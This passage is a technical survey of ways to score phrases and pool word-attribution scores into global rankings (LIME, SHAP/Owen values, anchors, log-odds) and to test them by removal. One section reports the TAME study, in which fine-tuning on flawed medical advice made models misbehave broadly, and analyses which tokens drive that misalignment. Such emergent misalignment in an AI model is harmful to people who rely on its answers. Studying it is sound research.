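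The documentation calls these results Owen values. Fulop argues that they are Winter values, which extend Owen values to several levels, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* notes that recursive Owen values are sometimes called Winter values. This disagreement is about terminology, so it matters less than settings that affect the numbers, such as the SHAP option that replaces a run of masked tokens with a single mask token.

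### How phrase scoring developed

Phrase scores predate today's language models. Murdoch and Szlam, whose ranked review phrases appeared in the previous section, worked with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which update an internal memory after each word. They scored a word by how much the memory changed when the network read it. Scoring the "not good" example in reading order would give "not" −0.2 and "good" −0.3, which assigns the whole interaction to the later word.

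A refined version of the method also allowed for information the network later forgets. It produced the 86.5% accuracy on restaurant reviews reported earlier, compared with 81.2% for the first version and 65.0% for phrases chosen by gradients. Other patterns came from a network that answers questions about films, such as "film adaptation of Charles Dickens'" for questions about writers. These patterns alone found the right answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the network. The program's mistake over "is a great", described earlier, occurred because it did not account for how the phrase interacts with the rest of the sentence.

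**Contextual decomposition.** Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, tried to isolate what a phrase contributes by itself. Their method splits every number inside the network into a part β that comes from the phrase and a part γ that involves anything else. When the network multiplies two such numbers, the product has four terms:

$$(\beta_1+\gamma_1)(\beta_2+\gamma_2)=\beta_1\beta_2+\beta_1\gamma_2+\gamma_1\beta_2+\gamma_1\gamma_2$$

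Only β₁β₂ counts towards the phrase. Curved functions don't split as neatly, so the method averages over the orders in which the terms can be added, as the Shapley value does. The phrase's score is the β that reaches the output. Subtracting the scores of the phrase's parts from it gives their interaction, as with the −0.9 above. These interactions clearly separated negations such as "isn't a bad film" from those such as "isn't very interesting".

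In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition gave "my favorite" a strongly positive score and "used to be" a strongly negative one. Older methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues also looked at film reviews in which a long passage had the opposite sentiment to the review as a whole. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive passages in negative reviews.

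That figure may not reflect an error in integrated gradients, because a positive phrase can have a negative share of the output in its context, as "very good" does above when its words' scores are summed. The test favors methods that score a phrase as if it stood alone. Contextual decomposition is also approximate, and *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) identifies one source of error as the way it divides credit between a phrase and the phrase's interactions with its context.

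**Agglomerative hierarchies.** Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended the method to other kinds of network and used it to find phrases. The procedure starts from the highest-scoring words and tries adding neighbouring words one at a time, giving priority to those that raise the score most, until it has covered the sentence. In their illustration, "very" joins "good" to make a strongly positive phrase, and adding "not" then makes the whole phrase negative.

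The resulting tree can show where a prediction went wrong. In one review, the network correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer passage about failing to lift the film "out of the ordinary" as negative. The error arose only when the two were combined and the total score became positive.

Singh and colleagues also ranked phrases by averaging each one's score over all the trees in which it appeared. The top negative phrases included "ultimately a pointless endeavour" and the single word "sleep". The ranking of "sleep" makes sense for film reviews, but it shows how closely such lists depend on the corpus. In a separate test, eleven graduate students picked the more accurate of two review classifiers significantly more often with the trees than with integrated gradients, but not significantly more often than with plain contextual decomposition.

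**Sampling and occlusion.** Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, showed that the scores from both of these methods still depend on the words around the phrase. Their alternative replaces up to ten neighbouring words with likely substitutes from a language model, masks the phrase, and averages the change in output over K = 20 sets of substitutes:

$$\phi(p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[s(\text{context}_k\text{ with }p)-s(\text{context}_k\text{ with }p\text{ masked})\big]$$

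They tested it on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. People have rated the sentiment of every phrase in each sentence's grammatical tree, and the table shows how closely each method's phrase scores correlate with those ratings.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Masking the phrase in its sentence | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Giving the model only the phrase | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Gradient-based SHAP (additive word scores) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
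| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Agglomerative version | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Sampling with contextual decomposition | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Sampling and occlusion did best on BERT, but additive word scores tied for second and did far better than contextual decomposition, which was built to capture interactions. On the LSTM, giving the model the phrase alone did about as well as the best methods. A method that can represent interactions therefore does not necessarily produce better phrase scores.

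The ratings are also human judgements, so the test measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

### Recent tests on finance, summaries and clinical notes

Fixed expressions are a natural first case because a glossary can supply the groups. *C-SHAP* (Menzio, Fersini and Paris, 2025) changes SHAP so that it always masks or keeps all the words in each of 492 financial terms together. The paper applies this to a model that classifies sentences from US Federal Reserve documents as positive, negative or neutral. In a sentence about "widening interest rate differentials", ordinary SHAP gave "interest" +0.024 and "rate" −0.006, while the new method gave each +0.012. The score of "differentials", which the method did not group with them, fell from 0.067 to 0.018.

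Three finance experts compared the two methods' explanations for 75 sentences containing "interest rate" or "interest rates". The methods were equivalent in 16 sentences. A majority of the experts preferred the new method in 54 of the other 59, and all three did in 49. But the experts had to check, among other criteria, whether the scores for "interest" and "rate" had the same direction and size, which the new method is designed to produce, so the result mostly shows that experts like explanations that keep a financial term intact.

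The corpus-wide ranking barely changed. The ten words with the highest average scores for positive sentences were the same under both methods, though two pairs of neighbours swapped places, and the ten for negative sentences didn't change. Words such as "strengthened" and "declined" dominate both lists. Because Menzio and colleagues ranked single words, "interest rate" could not have appeared in either list as a phrase. Still, better explanations of individual sentences don't necessarily produce a different ranking.

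For long texts, MExGen, the method from *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, first scores whole sentences. It then splits the few highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, leaves the others whole, and scores this mixture again. Because the models it explains produce text, it also has to convert their output into a number, such as the average log-probability of the original answer or the similarity between the original answer and the new one.

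The evaluation deleted the top-scored units, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how far the output moved from the original. MExGen's best version beat PartitionSHAP, another name for the PartitionExplainer method, in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. When Llama-3 answered questions about short passages, MExGen's summary score was 57.0 and PartitionSHAP's was 38.5. The exception was Flan-UL2 summarising news articles, where MExGen scored 32.1 and PartitionSHAP 33.2. PartitionSHAP was allowed at least as many model runs as MExGen.

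The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of better phrase boundaries, because the two methods also calculate their scores differently. In one test with the same units, MExGen's modified version of LIME clearly beat ordinary LIME, so the scoring explains at least part of the advantage. A survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners found that they considered the LIME variant significantly more faithful than the Shapley variant, although the two had performed very similarly on the deletion test.

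In *Using clinical notes to identify children with speech-language delay*, Shu, Fannin and colleagues (2026) used nested groups to rank phrases. At Duke University's health system, they matched 1,733 check-ups at which a child received a diagnosis code for speech-language delay with check-ups of similar children who never received one. They trained BioClinicalBERT, a version of BERT for medical text, to tell the two sets of notes apart. Its AUC on held-out notes was 0.98, meaning it would score a random note from the diagnosed group above a random note from the other group about 98% of the time.

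The ranking used phrases taken directly from the internal groups of PartitionExplainer's trees, ordered by mean Owen value. "Expressive speech delay", "speech delay" and "expressive speech" had the highest means, and all of the top twenty were positive. This method scores each phrase as a unit and needs no cut-off or rule for joining tokens afterwards.

However, groups in a tree can contain one another but can't partly overlap. If a note contains "expressive speech delay", the tree can isolate "expressive speech" or "speech delay", but not both. The means for these two phrases must therefore come from different occurrences, and some of the difference between the means may reflect where the tree split.

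The model also achieved an AUC of 0.99 on 7,016 check-ups from 2023. It flagged 725 of them, including 345 with no diagnosis code, and 136 of those 345 children later received one. This is good evidence that the notes contain early signs of concern. The evidence that the model relies on sensible clinical language is weaker. It is mostly that the top phrases look sensible, but several of them nearly restate the diagnosis.

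### What the methods cost and what they miss

Rerunning the model on altered texts takes the most computation. The figures below are for one 200-word note, with one token per word.

| Calculation | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 2²⁰⁰ |
| Nested groups, balanced tree, down to single tokens | about 29,000 |
| Deleting every unbroken run of words once | 20,100 |
| Sampling and occlusion for all sequences of up to three words | 23,880 |
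| Multi-level scoring (10 sentences, then 40 mixed units, 10 runs per unit) | 500 |

*Exclusion and Inclusion* (Maji, Bali and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula n(n + 1)/2, which produces the figure for deleting every sequence of consecutive words. Nested groups would need about 290 million model runs for 10,000 such notes, so analysts usually limit the number of runs. PartitionExplainer then stops splitting early and gives all tokens in an unsplit span the same score. Contextual decomposition takes less computation, at roughly one model run per phrase, but it needs access to the model's internals and separate rules for each type of layer.

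Multi-level scoring saves the most computation, but it can miss phrases whose effects cancel out. If a sentence contains one phrase that raises the output by 0.5 and another that lowers it by 0.5, the sentence as a whole may score near zero, and the method then never scores the phrases inside it.

A glossary contains only the expressions someone has listed. It would keep "interest rate" together but would not show that "no longer" reverses the meaning of the words after it.

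All of these methods look for phrases among neighbouring words, so interactions between distant words are harder for them. In "Denies fever, chills, weight loss or chest pain", "denies" changes the meaning of "pain" from seven words away. PartitionExplainer counts this interaction and gives half to each word's side of the tree, so "chest pain" gets a lower score in this note than in one where the patient has the symptom. But no small group contains just "denies" and "pain", so a list of phrases wouldn't show why the score fell. Averaging over the corpus then mixes notes that report chest pain with notes that rule it out.

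Jin and colleagues found that replacing more of the surrounding words improved their scores only up to a point, which they took as a sign that distant words rarely interact. Their evidence comes from film-review sentences of at most 52 words. Clinical notes are much longer, and a heading such as "Family history" can change the meaning of everything below it. But Shu and colleagues split long notes into overlapping pieces of 512 tokens and used the highest-scoring piece, so a heading in one piece can't change how their model processes a phrase that appears only in another.

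Checking all pairs of words in the 200-word note, however far apart, would take 20,101 runs, about as many as checking every unbroken phrase. Checking all triples would take another 1.3 million. Testing one suspected pair, such as "denies" and "pain", takes only four runs per note: one with the full text, one without "denies", one without "pain", and one without either.

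## How are scores from many documents turned into one ranking?

An aggregation function has to balance how often a word matters against how much it matters each time. Published formulas do this so differently that, from the same scores, the top-ranked word can be a common article such as "the", a medical term or a typing error.

### Three formulas and three words

Suppose the surgery classifier has labelled 10,000 notes, half as "surgery" and half as "no surgery". LIME gives each word one score per note, so "occurrence" below means a note containing the word. "The" occurs in every note, "haemorrhage" in 200 surgery notes, and the misspelling "apendicitis" in one surgery note.

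| Word | Occurrences | Score each time | Root of the sum | Average | Homogeneity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10,000 | 0.01 | **10.0** | 0.01 | 0 |
| haemorrhage | 200 | 0.30 | 7.7 | 0.30 | **7.7** |
| apendicitis | 1 | 0.90 | 0.9 | **0.90** | 0.9 |

Each formula puts a different word first.

**Root of the sum.** The original LIME paper used this formula to choose which documents to show a person:

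$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

Here W_ij is the score of word j in document i. The square root doesn't change a plain ranking, because a larger sum always has a larger root. Van der Linden and colleagues point out two assumptions behind the formula. The first is that a higher score means a larger effect, even across documents. This is doubtful because the size of a score also depends on how many words the explanation contains and on the probability it explains. The second is that more frequent words matter more, and "the" is an obvious counterexample.

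**Average per occurrence.** Dividing by the number of documents in which the word has a nonzero score removes the advantage of frequent words:

$$I_j=\frac{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}{\#\{i: W_{ij}\neq 0\}}$$

This formula assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. Suppose "shuttle" scores 0.50 in 100 posts about space and 0.02 in 400 posts about other subjects. Its average is 0.116, which doesn't represent either group. The formula also treats an average of one score and an average of 200 scores as equally reliable, which is why the misspelling ranks first.

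**Homogeneity weighting.** Van der Linden and colleagues designed this formula to lower the score of words whose importance is spread over many classes. It first computes what share of a word's importance falls in each class c, where S_c is the set of documents that the model assigns to that class:

$$p_{cj}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_c}|W_{ij}|}}{\sum_{c'}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_{c'}}|W_{ij}|}},\qquad H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}$$

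The Shannon entropy H is zero if all the importance falls in one class, and highest if every class has an equal share. The formula rescales it to run from 0 to 1 across the vocabulary and uses it to shrink the root of the sum:

$$I_j^{H}=\left(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\right)\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

"The" has a total of 50 in each class, so both shares are 1/2 and the entropy H is log 2, the maximum for two classes, which gives the word a weight of 0. The other two words each have an entropy of 0 and a weight of 1, so their order depends only on the root of the sum, and "haemorrhage" ranks far above the misspelling.

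This method assumes that a word is uninformative if it is important in several classes, which can be wrong when there are many classes. In a collection of twenty newsgroups, "season" might separate baseball and hockey from the other eighteen, but an even split of its importance between those two would lower its score by 23% (if some other word is spread evenly over all twenty).

A word's weight also depends on class sizes. If the classifier had labelled 9,000 of the notes "surgery", the shares for "the" would be 0.75 and 0.25, and its weight could rise from 0 to 0.19 although the model treats the word exactly as before. Taking absolute values can also make a word look inconsistent when it always pushes the same way. If "haemorrhage" always pushes towards surgery but other words outweigh it in some notes, its scores in those notes count as importance for "no surgery".

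Van der Linden and colleagues compared the top ten words for eight newsgroups under different ways of combining scores. Ranking by the root of the summed scores put the same common words and punctuation marks at the top for several newsgroups. Ranking by the average score gave more meaningful words, but they formed clear groups for only a minority of the newsgroups. Homogeneity weighting gave distinctive words for most newsgroups.

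None of the three formulas accounts for the fact that scores from different documents may not be comparable. *NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by multiplying each absolute score by its share of the total in its own explanation before averaging. A word that scores 0.30 contributes 0.15 if its explanation totals 0.60, but only 0.03 if the total is 3.00. In a survey with 83 usable responses, this method received 939 of 1,660 votes for the best explanation, but the survey used pictures of handwritten digits. On text, a misspelling that dominates one short note would still rank first.

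### A probability-based estimate for anchors

With a fixed cut-off such as 0.95, the anchor test classifies each token as an anchor or not. For each class, Mor and colleagues count how many occurrences of a word are anchors (A⁺) and how many are not (A⁻). The root of the sum then becomes √A⁺, and the average becomes A⁺/(A⁺ + A⁻).

The weaknesses carry over. The test is noisy, so "the" sometimes passes. A word that occurs once and passes gets the highest possible average. Homogeneity weighting hardly helps, because most words are anchors in at most one class and so have almost no entropy.

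Mor and colleagues' alternative starts from a simple model of how the words in a document arise. Every non-anchor is a random draw from a background distribution p. Every anchor is, with probability α, a draw from a separate distribution q of influential words, and otherwise a false alarm drawn from p. The q that best fits the observed documents is approximately

$$\tilde q(w)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^{+}(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^{+}(w')}-\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\cdot\frac{A^{-}(w)}{\sum_{w'}A^{-}(w')}$$

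They set α to 0.5, so the score is twice the word's share of all anchors minus its share of all non-anchors. Here is an invented example with 4,000 anchors and 50,000 non-anchors in total.

| Word | Anchors | Non-anchors | √A⁺ | Average | Probability-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 100 | 4,900 | **10.0** | 0.02 | −0.048 |
| haemorrhage | 60 | 140 | 7.7 | 0.30 | **0.027** |
| apendicitis | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | **1.00** | 0.0005 |

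(A smoothing step afterwards makes every value positive without changing the order.)

"The" drops to the bottom of the ranking because it makes up 2.5% of the anchors but 9.8% of the non-anchors. The misspelling stays low because it accounts for only one in 4,000 anchors. Setting α to 0.5 assumes that half of all anchors are false alarms. With α = 1, the second term disappears and the ranking is the same as for √A⁺. The formula ignores word order because the underlying model draws each word independently.

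In one of Mor and colleagues' experiments, a model sorted Amazon reviews of home products into spam and non-spam. For one of the two classes, ranking words by their average score put "castle", "boys", "visited", "wars" and "kumar" at the top. The top ten under √A⁺ included "great" and "love", but also "and", "my" and "I". The list from the probability-based formula began with "great", "love", "best", "excellent" and "perfect". On tweets about the coronavirus, √A⁺ ranked "corona" among the top twenty words for positive sentiment, while the probability-based formula ranked it about 750th. The lower rank seems right for a word that must appear in many of the tweets. However, removal tests did not show a clear difference between the two formulas.

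### Finding the top words without testing everything

Anchors are slow to pool across documents because every token in every document needs its own test. Each test makes many copies of the document, masks other words in them, fills the gaps with suggestions from a language model and runs the classifier on the results. Mor and colleagues needed almost two days to process 10,000 documents with the released software. Better code reduced this to a little over an hour, which is still slow for someone exploring a model interactively.

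An analyst usually needs only the top k words, so the algorithm can skip words that have no realistic chance of reaching the list:

1. **Order.** Sort the documents by the classifier's confidence, highest first.
2. **Update.** Test the tokens in the next document, add the results to the running counts and recalculate each word's provisional score.
3. **Keep.** Store the k words with the highest provisional scores.
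4. **Skip.** For any other word, calculate the score it would have if all its remaining occurrences were anchors. If that is still below the lowest score on the list, stop testing the word.

If the analyst wants the top twenty words by √A⁺ and the twentieth word has 90 anchors so far, the algorithm can skip a word with 30 anchors and 50 occurrences left, because that word can reach 80 at most. Skipping such words cuts the running time by 30–40%. With √A⁺, it can't exclude a word that belongs in the top twenty, because anchor counts never fall. Under the average or the probability-based formula, the score of a word on the list can fall later, so a skipped word might have belonged there.

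The remaining time savings come from reducing the computation each test needs. The language model chooses among 50 substitutes for a masked word instead of 500. The algorithm also requires less statistical certainty from each test because it combines many tests. If a word has often been an anchor, the algorithm lowers the required rate of unchanged predictions from 0.95 to as little as 0.55. It also leaves out stop words and words with fewer than five occurrences. Together these changes make the calculation up to 30 times faster, and the resulting lists generally share about 80% of their words with those from the slow version. The user can also stop at any point and keep the current list.

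Mor and colleagues used only documents of up to 200 characters because they found fewer anchors and less meaningful results in longer ones. Most clinical notes are far longer. The method also ranks only single words, and extending it to phrases would greatly increase the number of candidates.

### Choices outside the formula

**Signed or absolute scores.** A word that scores +0.40 in 100 notes and −0.40 in another 100 has a signed average of 0 and an absolute average of 0.40. The signed average shows the word's net effect on the prediction, while the absolute average shows how strong its effect is regardless of direction. Neither shows that the word works in both directions, so it helps to also report the share of positive scores.

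Sometimes an analyst can separate a word's uses into groups before pooling their scores. Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, analysed a model whose tokens are codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. A high and a low result on the same test can have opposite effects, so they pooled low, moderate and high results as separate tokens. In free text, the equivalent would be to separate "fever" from "no fever".

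*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) selects a few local explanations that together reproduce the model's predictions for most of the data, instead of pooling the scores. It reports that five explanations are enough for many problems. The method needs explanations that can also make predictions for other inputs, so it probably suits tables with fixed columns better than notes that share few words.

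**Minimum counts.** The simplest protection against misspellings is a fixed minimum, such as the five occurrences that Mor and colleagues require. Du and colleagues use a gradual version. For a word with n occurrences and a threshold k, they multiply the average score by

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

With k = 10, the misspelling falls to 0, "haemorrhage" drops only from 0.30 to 0.285, and "the" stays at about 0.01. This ranks the same word first as homogeneity weighting does, without using the classes. But a rare and important word can lose most of its score. If "aneurysm" occurs 12 times with an average of 0.60, its adjusted score is 0.10, even if all twelve scores are nearly identical. The formula judges reliability only by the number of scores and ignores how much they vary.

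Some analysts keep only the highest-scoring words in each document before pooling. This removes a lot of noise, but each word's average then covers only the documents where it scored high enough to be kept. If a word scores 0.20 in ten notes and 0.01 in another ninety, its average across all of them is 0.029. If it is kept only in the first ten, its average becomes 0.20.

The same filter helps with a related task, finding the training documents a model learned something from. In one test from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), scoring each document by only its top ten tokens raised the share of correct documents found from 0.01 to 0.30. This result supports using the filter to rank documents, where a few relevant tokens can be enough, but gives little reason to use it to rank words, where low scores are also evidence.

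**Correct predictions only.** Lee, Haedo-Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *BiPETE*, predict alcohol and substance use disorders from the health records of patients with depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. They discard every case that the model got wrong. For each remaining code t, they divide its average score among correctly identified patients by its average among correctly identified controls:

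$$RC(t)=\frac{A_{TP}(t)}{A_{TN}(t)}$$

The paper excludes codes that appear in less than 1% of either group or whose two average scores have opposite signs. It treats a ratio above 1 as a sign of higher risk, but a code that averages −0.20 among patients and −0.05 among controls has a ratio of 4 even though it lowers the predicted risk in both groups. Ratios also become very large when the denominator is close to zero. The highest is 270, for nerve disorders of the lower limb, based on 50 patients and 146 controls. The table of high-risk indicators includes flatulence with a ratio of 0.06, which may be a misprint, because under the paper's rule that ratio means lower risk.

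Leaving out documents that the model gets wrong makes sense for studying how it reaches correct answers. It is a poor choice for finding shortcuts, because most of the visible harm from a misleading word occurs in those documents.

All the formulas above can produce a ranking for a single class if the sums cover only the documents assigned to that class. "Shuttle" then scores 0.50 for the space class, compared with 0.116 overall. With two classes and signed scores, a single list gives much of the same information, because its two ends correspond to the two classes. With twenty classes, a score usually concerns only the predicted class, so separate lists are much easier to interpret.

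### A complete recipe from a study of kidney tumours

Fan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy From Radiology Reports*, describe nearly every step from scores to ranking. They used records from 967 patients at University of Florida Health, 74% of whom had malignant tumours. A large language model extracted the passage about the kidneys from each scan report. A version of BERT for radiology reports then processed that passage, and the final classifier combined the result with laboratory values, other clinical data and a list of tumour features. Its AUC on held-out patients was 0.81. They ranked the words in the kidney passages as follows:

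1. **Score.** Run integrated gradients with 50 steps on each test report, and add up the absolute values over the coordinates of each token's embedding.
2. **Merge.** Average the scores of a word's pieces.
3. **Filter.** Remove words of one or two letters, then keep the 15 highest-scoring words in each report.
4. **Pool.** Add up each word's scores over all reports and divide by the number of times it was kept.
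5. **Repeat.** Do the same for five models trained on different parts of the data, average the results and list the top 15 words.

The words "greater", "irregularly" and "huge" scored highest. They look sensible in the context of the examples. One report describes a lesion whose density on the scan was "greater than expected for simple cyst", and another describes an irregularly enhancing mass.

However, the paper interprets a larger score as a stronger push towards malignancy, which isn't justified because step 1 removes the direction of each effect. If a token had only two coordinates, with scores of +0.30 and −0.28, its signed total would be 0.02, but this recipe would give it 0.58. The paper's examples include "unchanged" and "simple" as important words in a report that the model correctly classified as benign. A word could therefore be on the list because it points to a benign tumour.

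The filter also removes "no", which has two letters, so the ranking cannot show whether the model responded to "enhancing mass" or "no enhancing mass". The recipe sets no minimum count either, so a word that scores high in only two or three of the about 193 test reports could reach the top. Averaging over five models doesn't solve this, because the explanations for all five come from the same test reports.

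These problems would be fairly easy to fix. The analysts could keep the signs and the word "no", make separate lists for malignant and benign predictions, and print the number of reports beside each word. Readers can see the problems only because Fan and colleagues describe the steps so clearly.

### Rankings that need no explanation method

A linear classifier comes with a global ranking. Logistic regression on word counts, for example, predicts

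$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=b+\sum_j w_j x_j$$

where x_j is the number of times word j occurs. Each further occurrence adds w_j to the log-odds, whatever the rest of the document contains. The weight is the same in every document, so there is nothing to pool. It has a sign and it describes the model exactly, although words that usually occur together may share their weight in arbitrary ways. A linear model on single words also can't represent "not good" as anything except "not" plus "good".

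Whether the weights are a good substitute depends on how much less accurate the simple model is. In Lee and colleagues' data on patients with depression, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.84 and the neural network 0.96, so a list of weights would leave out much of what the network had learned. For patients with post-traumatic stress disorder, a simple method that treats all codes as independent reached 0.94, against 0.97 for the network, though its results varied a lot between test splits. When the gap is that small, the simple model's list may be all an analyst needs.

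It is also possible to do without any classifier and compare word counts between two groups of documents. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, developed a widely used way to do this, which Monroe and colleagues applied to partisan and gender differences in US Senate speeches. Their method uses a Dirichlet prior, which works like adding the same imaginary text to both groups before counting. If a word then occurs a times among the A words of the first group and b times among the B words of the second, the log-odds ratio is

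$$\delta=\log\frac{a}{A-a}-\log\frac{b}{B-b}$$

The imaginary text pulls the two groups' frequencies towards each other. *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016) gives the approximate variance:

$$\sigma^2\approx\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}$$

Dividing δ by its standard deviation σ gives a z-score. The table assumes 100,000 words in each group of notes and 10,000 imaginary words in the same proportions as the whole collection.

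| Word | Surgery notes | Other notes | Log-odds ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| haemorrhage | 200 | 0 | 3.05 | 9.4 |
| apendicitis | 1 | 0 | 3.04 | 0.7 |

"Haemorrhage" and the misspelling have almost the same log-odds ratio, because both occur only in surgery notes. The misspelling gets a lower z-score because it occurs only once, which is weak evidence. Unlike a minimum count, this penalty follows from the uncertainty of the estimate. But a very common word can get a high z-score from a small difference in frequency. If "the" occurred 5,300 times in the surgery notes, 6% more often than in the others, its z-score would be about 3.

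The choice of prior affects the numbers. *A Data-driven Investigation of Euphemistic Language* (2025), which compares 19th-century newspapers from the American North and South, uses the word counts of the entire collection as its prior. In the example above, this would reduce both log-odds ratios to about 0.69 but keep "haemorrhage" well ahead on the z-score. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) instead adds the same small constant for every word. It also calculates z-scores separately on two benchmarks and ranks each word by the lower one, so a word has to be distinctive on both to reach the top.

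All of these count-based lists directly support claims about the corpus, and they take very little computation to produce. They are useful to compare with any ranking of attribution scores. If the two lists are nearly the same, the explanation method has added little information about the documents. Words that rank high on one list and low on the other are more interesting, because the model may be ignoring a strong pattern or relying on a weak one.

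### Comparing groups of words with a base rate

An analyst can test whether a kind of word appears among the top scores more often than chance would predict, instead of ranking individual words. *TAME* (Masud and Parvez, 2026) uses this approach to study emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow set of flawed examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. The flawed examples were 6,849 answers containing bad medical advice. The paper scores each token by how much this training raised the model's probability of producing it, so the scores apply to training text, not to a classifier's input.

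The highest-scoring tokens in a Llama model were mostly non-medical. Medical terms made up 2.9% of all tokens but only 0.44% of the total score of the top 1% of tokens. Words that express certainty or reassurance, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", made up 5.3% of all tokens and 12.9% of that score.

There was a possible confusion, however. Training tends to change the probability of surprising tokens more, and the scores had a correlation of 0.68 with surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the original model gave a token. Certainty words might rank high only because they are harder to predict than "of" or "the". So Masud and Parvez sorted the tokens into five equal bands by surprisal and calculated the enrichment of each category c within each band q:

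$$E(c,q)=\frac{P(c\mid \text{top }1\%,\,q)}{P(c\mid q)}$$

If certainty words make up 5% of the tokens in a band but 10% of its top-scored tokens, the enrichment is 2. The table shows the results for certainty words.

| Model | Most predictable fifth | 2 | 3 | 4 | Least predictable fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1.76 | 1.03 | 1.86 | 2.18 | 2.02 |
| Qwen | 1.10 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

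The two models look similar overall but differ within bands. Enrichment remains in almost every band for Llama, but for Qwen the median across bands is only 1.10, compared with 2.6 overall. Masud and Parvez conclude that predictability largely explains the Qwen result, although some enrichment remains in the two least predictable bands.

They then trained new, smaller models without any training signal from the top-scored 40% of tokens. The Llama version gave misaligned answers 0.4% of the time, compared with 8.6% after ordinary training and 8.0% when they left out a random 40%. This shows that the scores pick out tokens that matter for misalignment, but not that the certainty words are responsible, because 40% of the tokens is far more than the 5.3% in that category. The word list is also fairly broad and includes "no", "not" and "any".

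The same check would be useful for text classifiers, especially when summing over word pieces raises the scores of rare technical words. Comparing medical terms with other words that have a similar frequency or the same number of pieces would show whether the medical terms rank high only because they are rare.

### Grouping words into topics

TopEx, the method that Havaldar and colleagues developed for comparing models, combines words with related meanings. It first gives each word w a global score g_w, using either the sum or the average of its absolute Shapley values. The score of topic t is then

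$$G_t=\sum_{w} P(t\mid w)\,g_w$$

where P(t|w) says how strongly the word belongs to the topic. The topics can come from a dictionary such as LIWC, which sorts words into categories like anxiety and positive emotion, or from a statistical model that finds words which tend to occur in the same documents.

Havaldar and colleagues trained two language models, DistilRoBERTa and GPT-2, to recognise five-star restaurant and business reviews. A topic about dining was more important for DistilRoBERTa, and one about negativity was more important for GPT-2. This difference would be hard to see in two lists of thousands of words. Topics also group rare words and different ways of saying the same thing, which a word list would keep as separate entries.

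The formula has the same length problem as phrases, because a topic with more words has more terms in its sum. With average word scores, a word that occurs once also contributes as much as a word with the same average that occurs a thousand times. A topic with many rare words can therefore score highly while having little influence on the model's predictions.

The standard method adds up absolute values, so if "delicious" scores +0.40 and "bland" scores −0.30 in one review, it adds 0.70 to the food topic. Havaldar and colleagues also describe a version that adds the signed scores within each document before taking the absolute value, which gives 0.10. This version preserves completeness within each review, so 0.10 is the size of the topic's net contribution to that prediction. The 0.70 is more useful for finding out whether the model uses food words at all.

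## Do the rankings show what the model relies on?

The formulas above turn the same scores into very different lists, and the arithmetic alone can't show which list best describes the model. The usual check is a removal test, which deletes the highest-ranked words from the documents and measures how far the model's predictions fall. If the model relies on those words, its predictions should fall faster than they do after random deletions.

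### How the removal test works

Van der Linden and colleagues adapted a test for single explanations called AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. The curve plots the model's output against the number of deleted words, so a faster fall leaves more area above it. The global version works as follows:

1. **Predict.** Run the model on a document and record its probability for the class it predicts.
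2. **Sort.** Put the document's words in the order of the global ranking.
3. **Delete.** Remove the highest-ranked word, run the model again and record the drop from the original probability.
4. **Repeat.** Continue down the order until K words are gone.
5. **Average.** Take the mean drop over all steps and all documents.

$$\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{global}}=\frac{1}{K+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{K} f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big\rangle$$

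Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the document without its k highest-ranked words, and the angle brackets stand for the average over documents.

Suppose a ranking puts "appendicitis" above "fever" and "fever" above "suspected". Deleting these words in that order from the four-word note in the first section might lower the probability of surgery from 0.85 to 0.30, then 0.25, then 0.15. The drops from 0.85 are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, so the note scores 1.85/4 = 0.46. Deleting the same words in reverse order might give drops of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.70, for a score of 0.21. The score therefore depends on how early the influential words come in the ranking.

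 This version, per-document deletion, uses the whole ranking, but readers of a published list see only its top 10 or 20 entries. Mor and colleagues therefore test only those. They delete every occurrence of the listed words, one word after another, and leave documents that contain none of them unchanged:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}^{k}(c)=\frac{1}{k+1}\,\operatorname*{avg}_{d\in S_c}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[f_c(d)-f_c(d^{\,i})\big]$$

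S_c is the set of documents that the model assigns to class c, f_c is its probability for that class, and dⁱ is the document without the top i words on the list.

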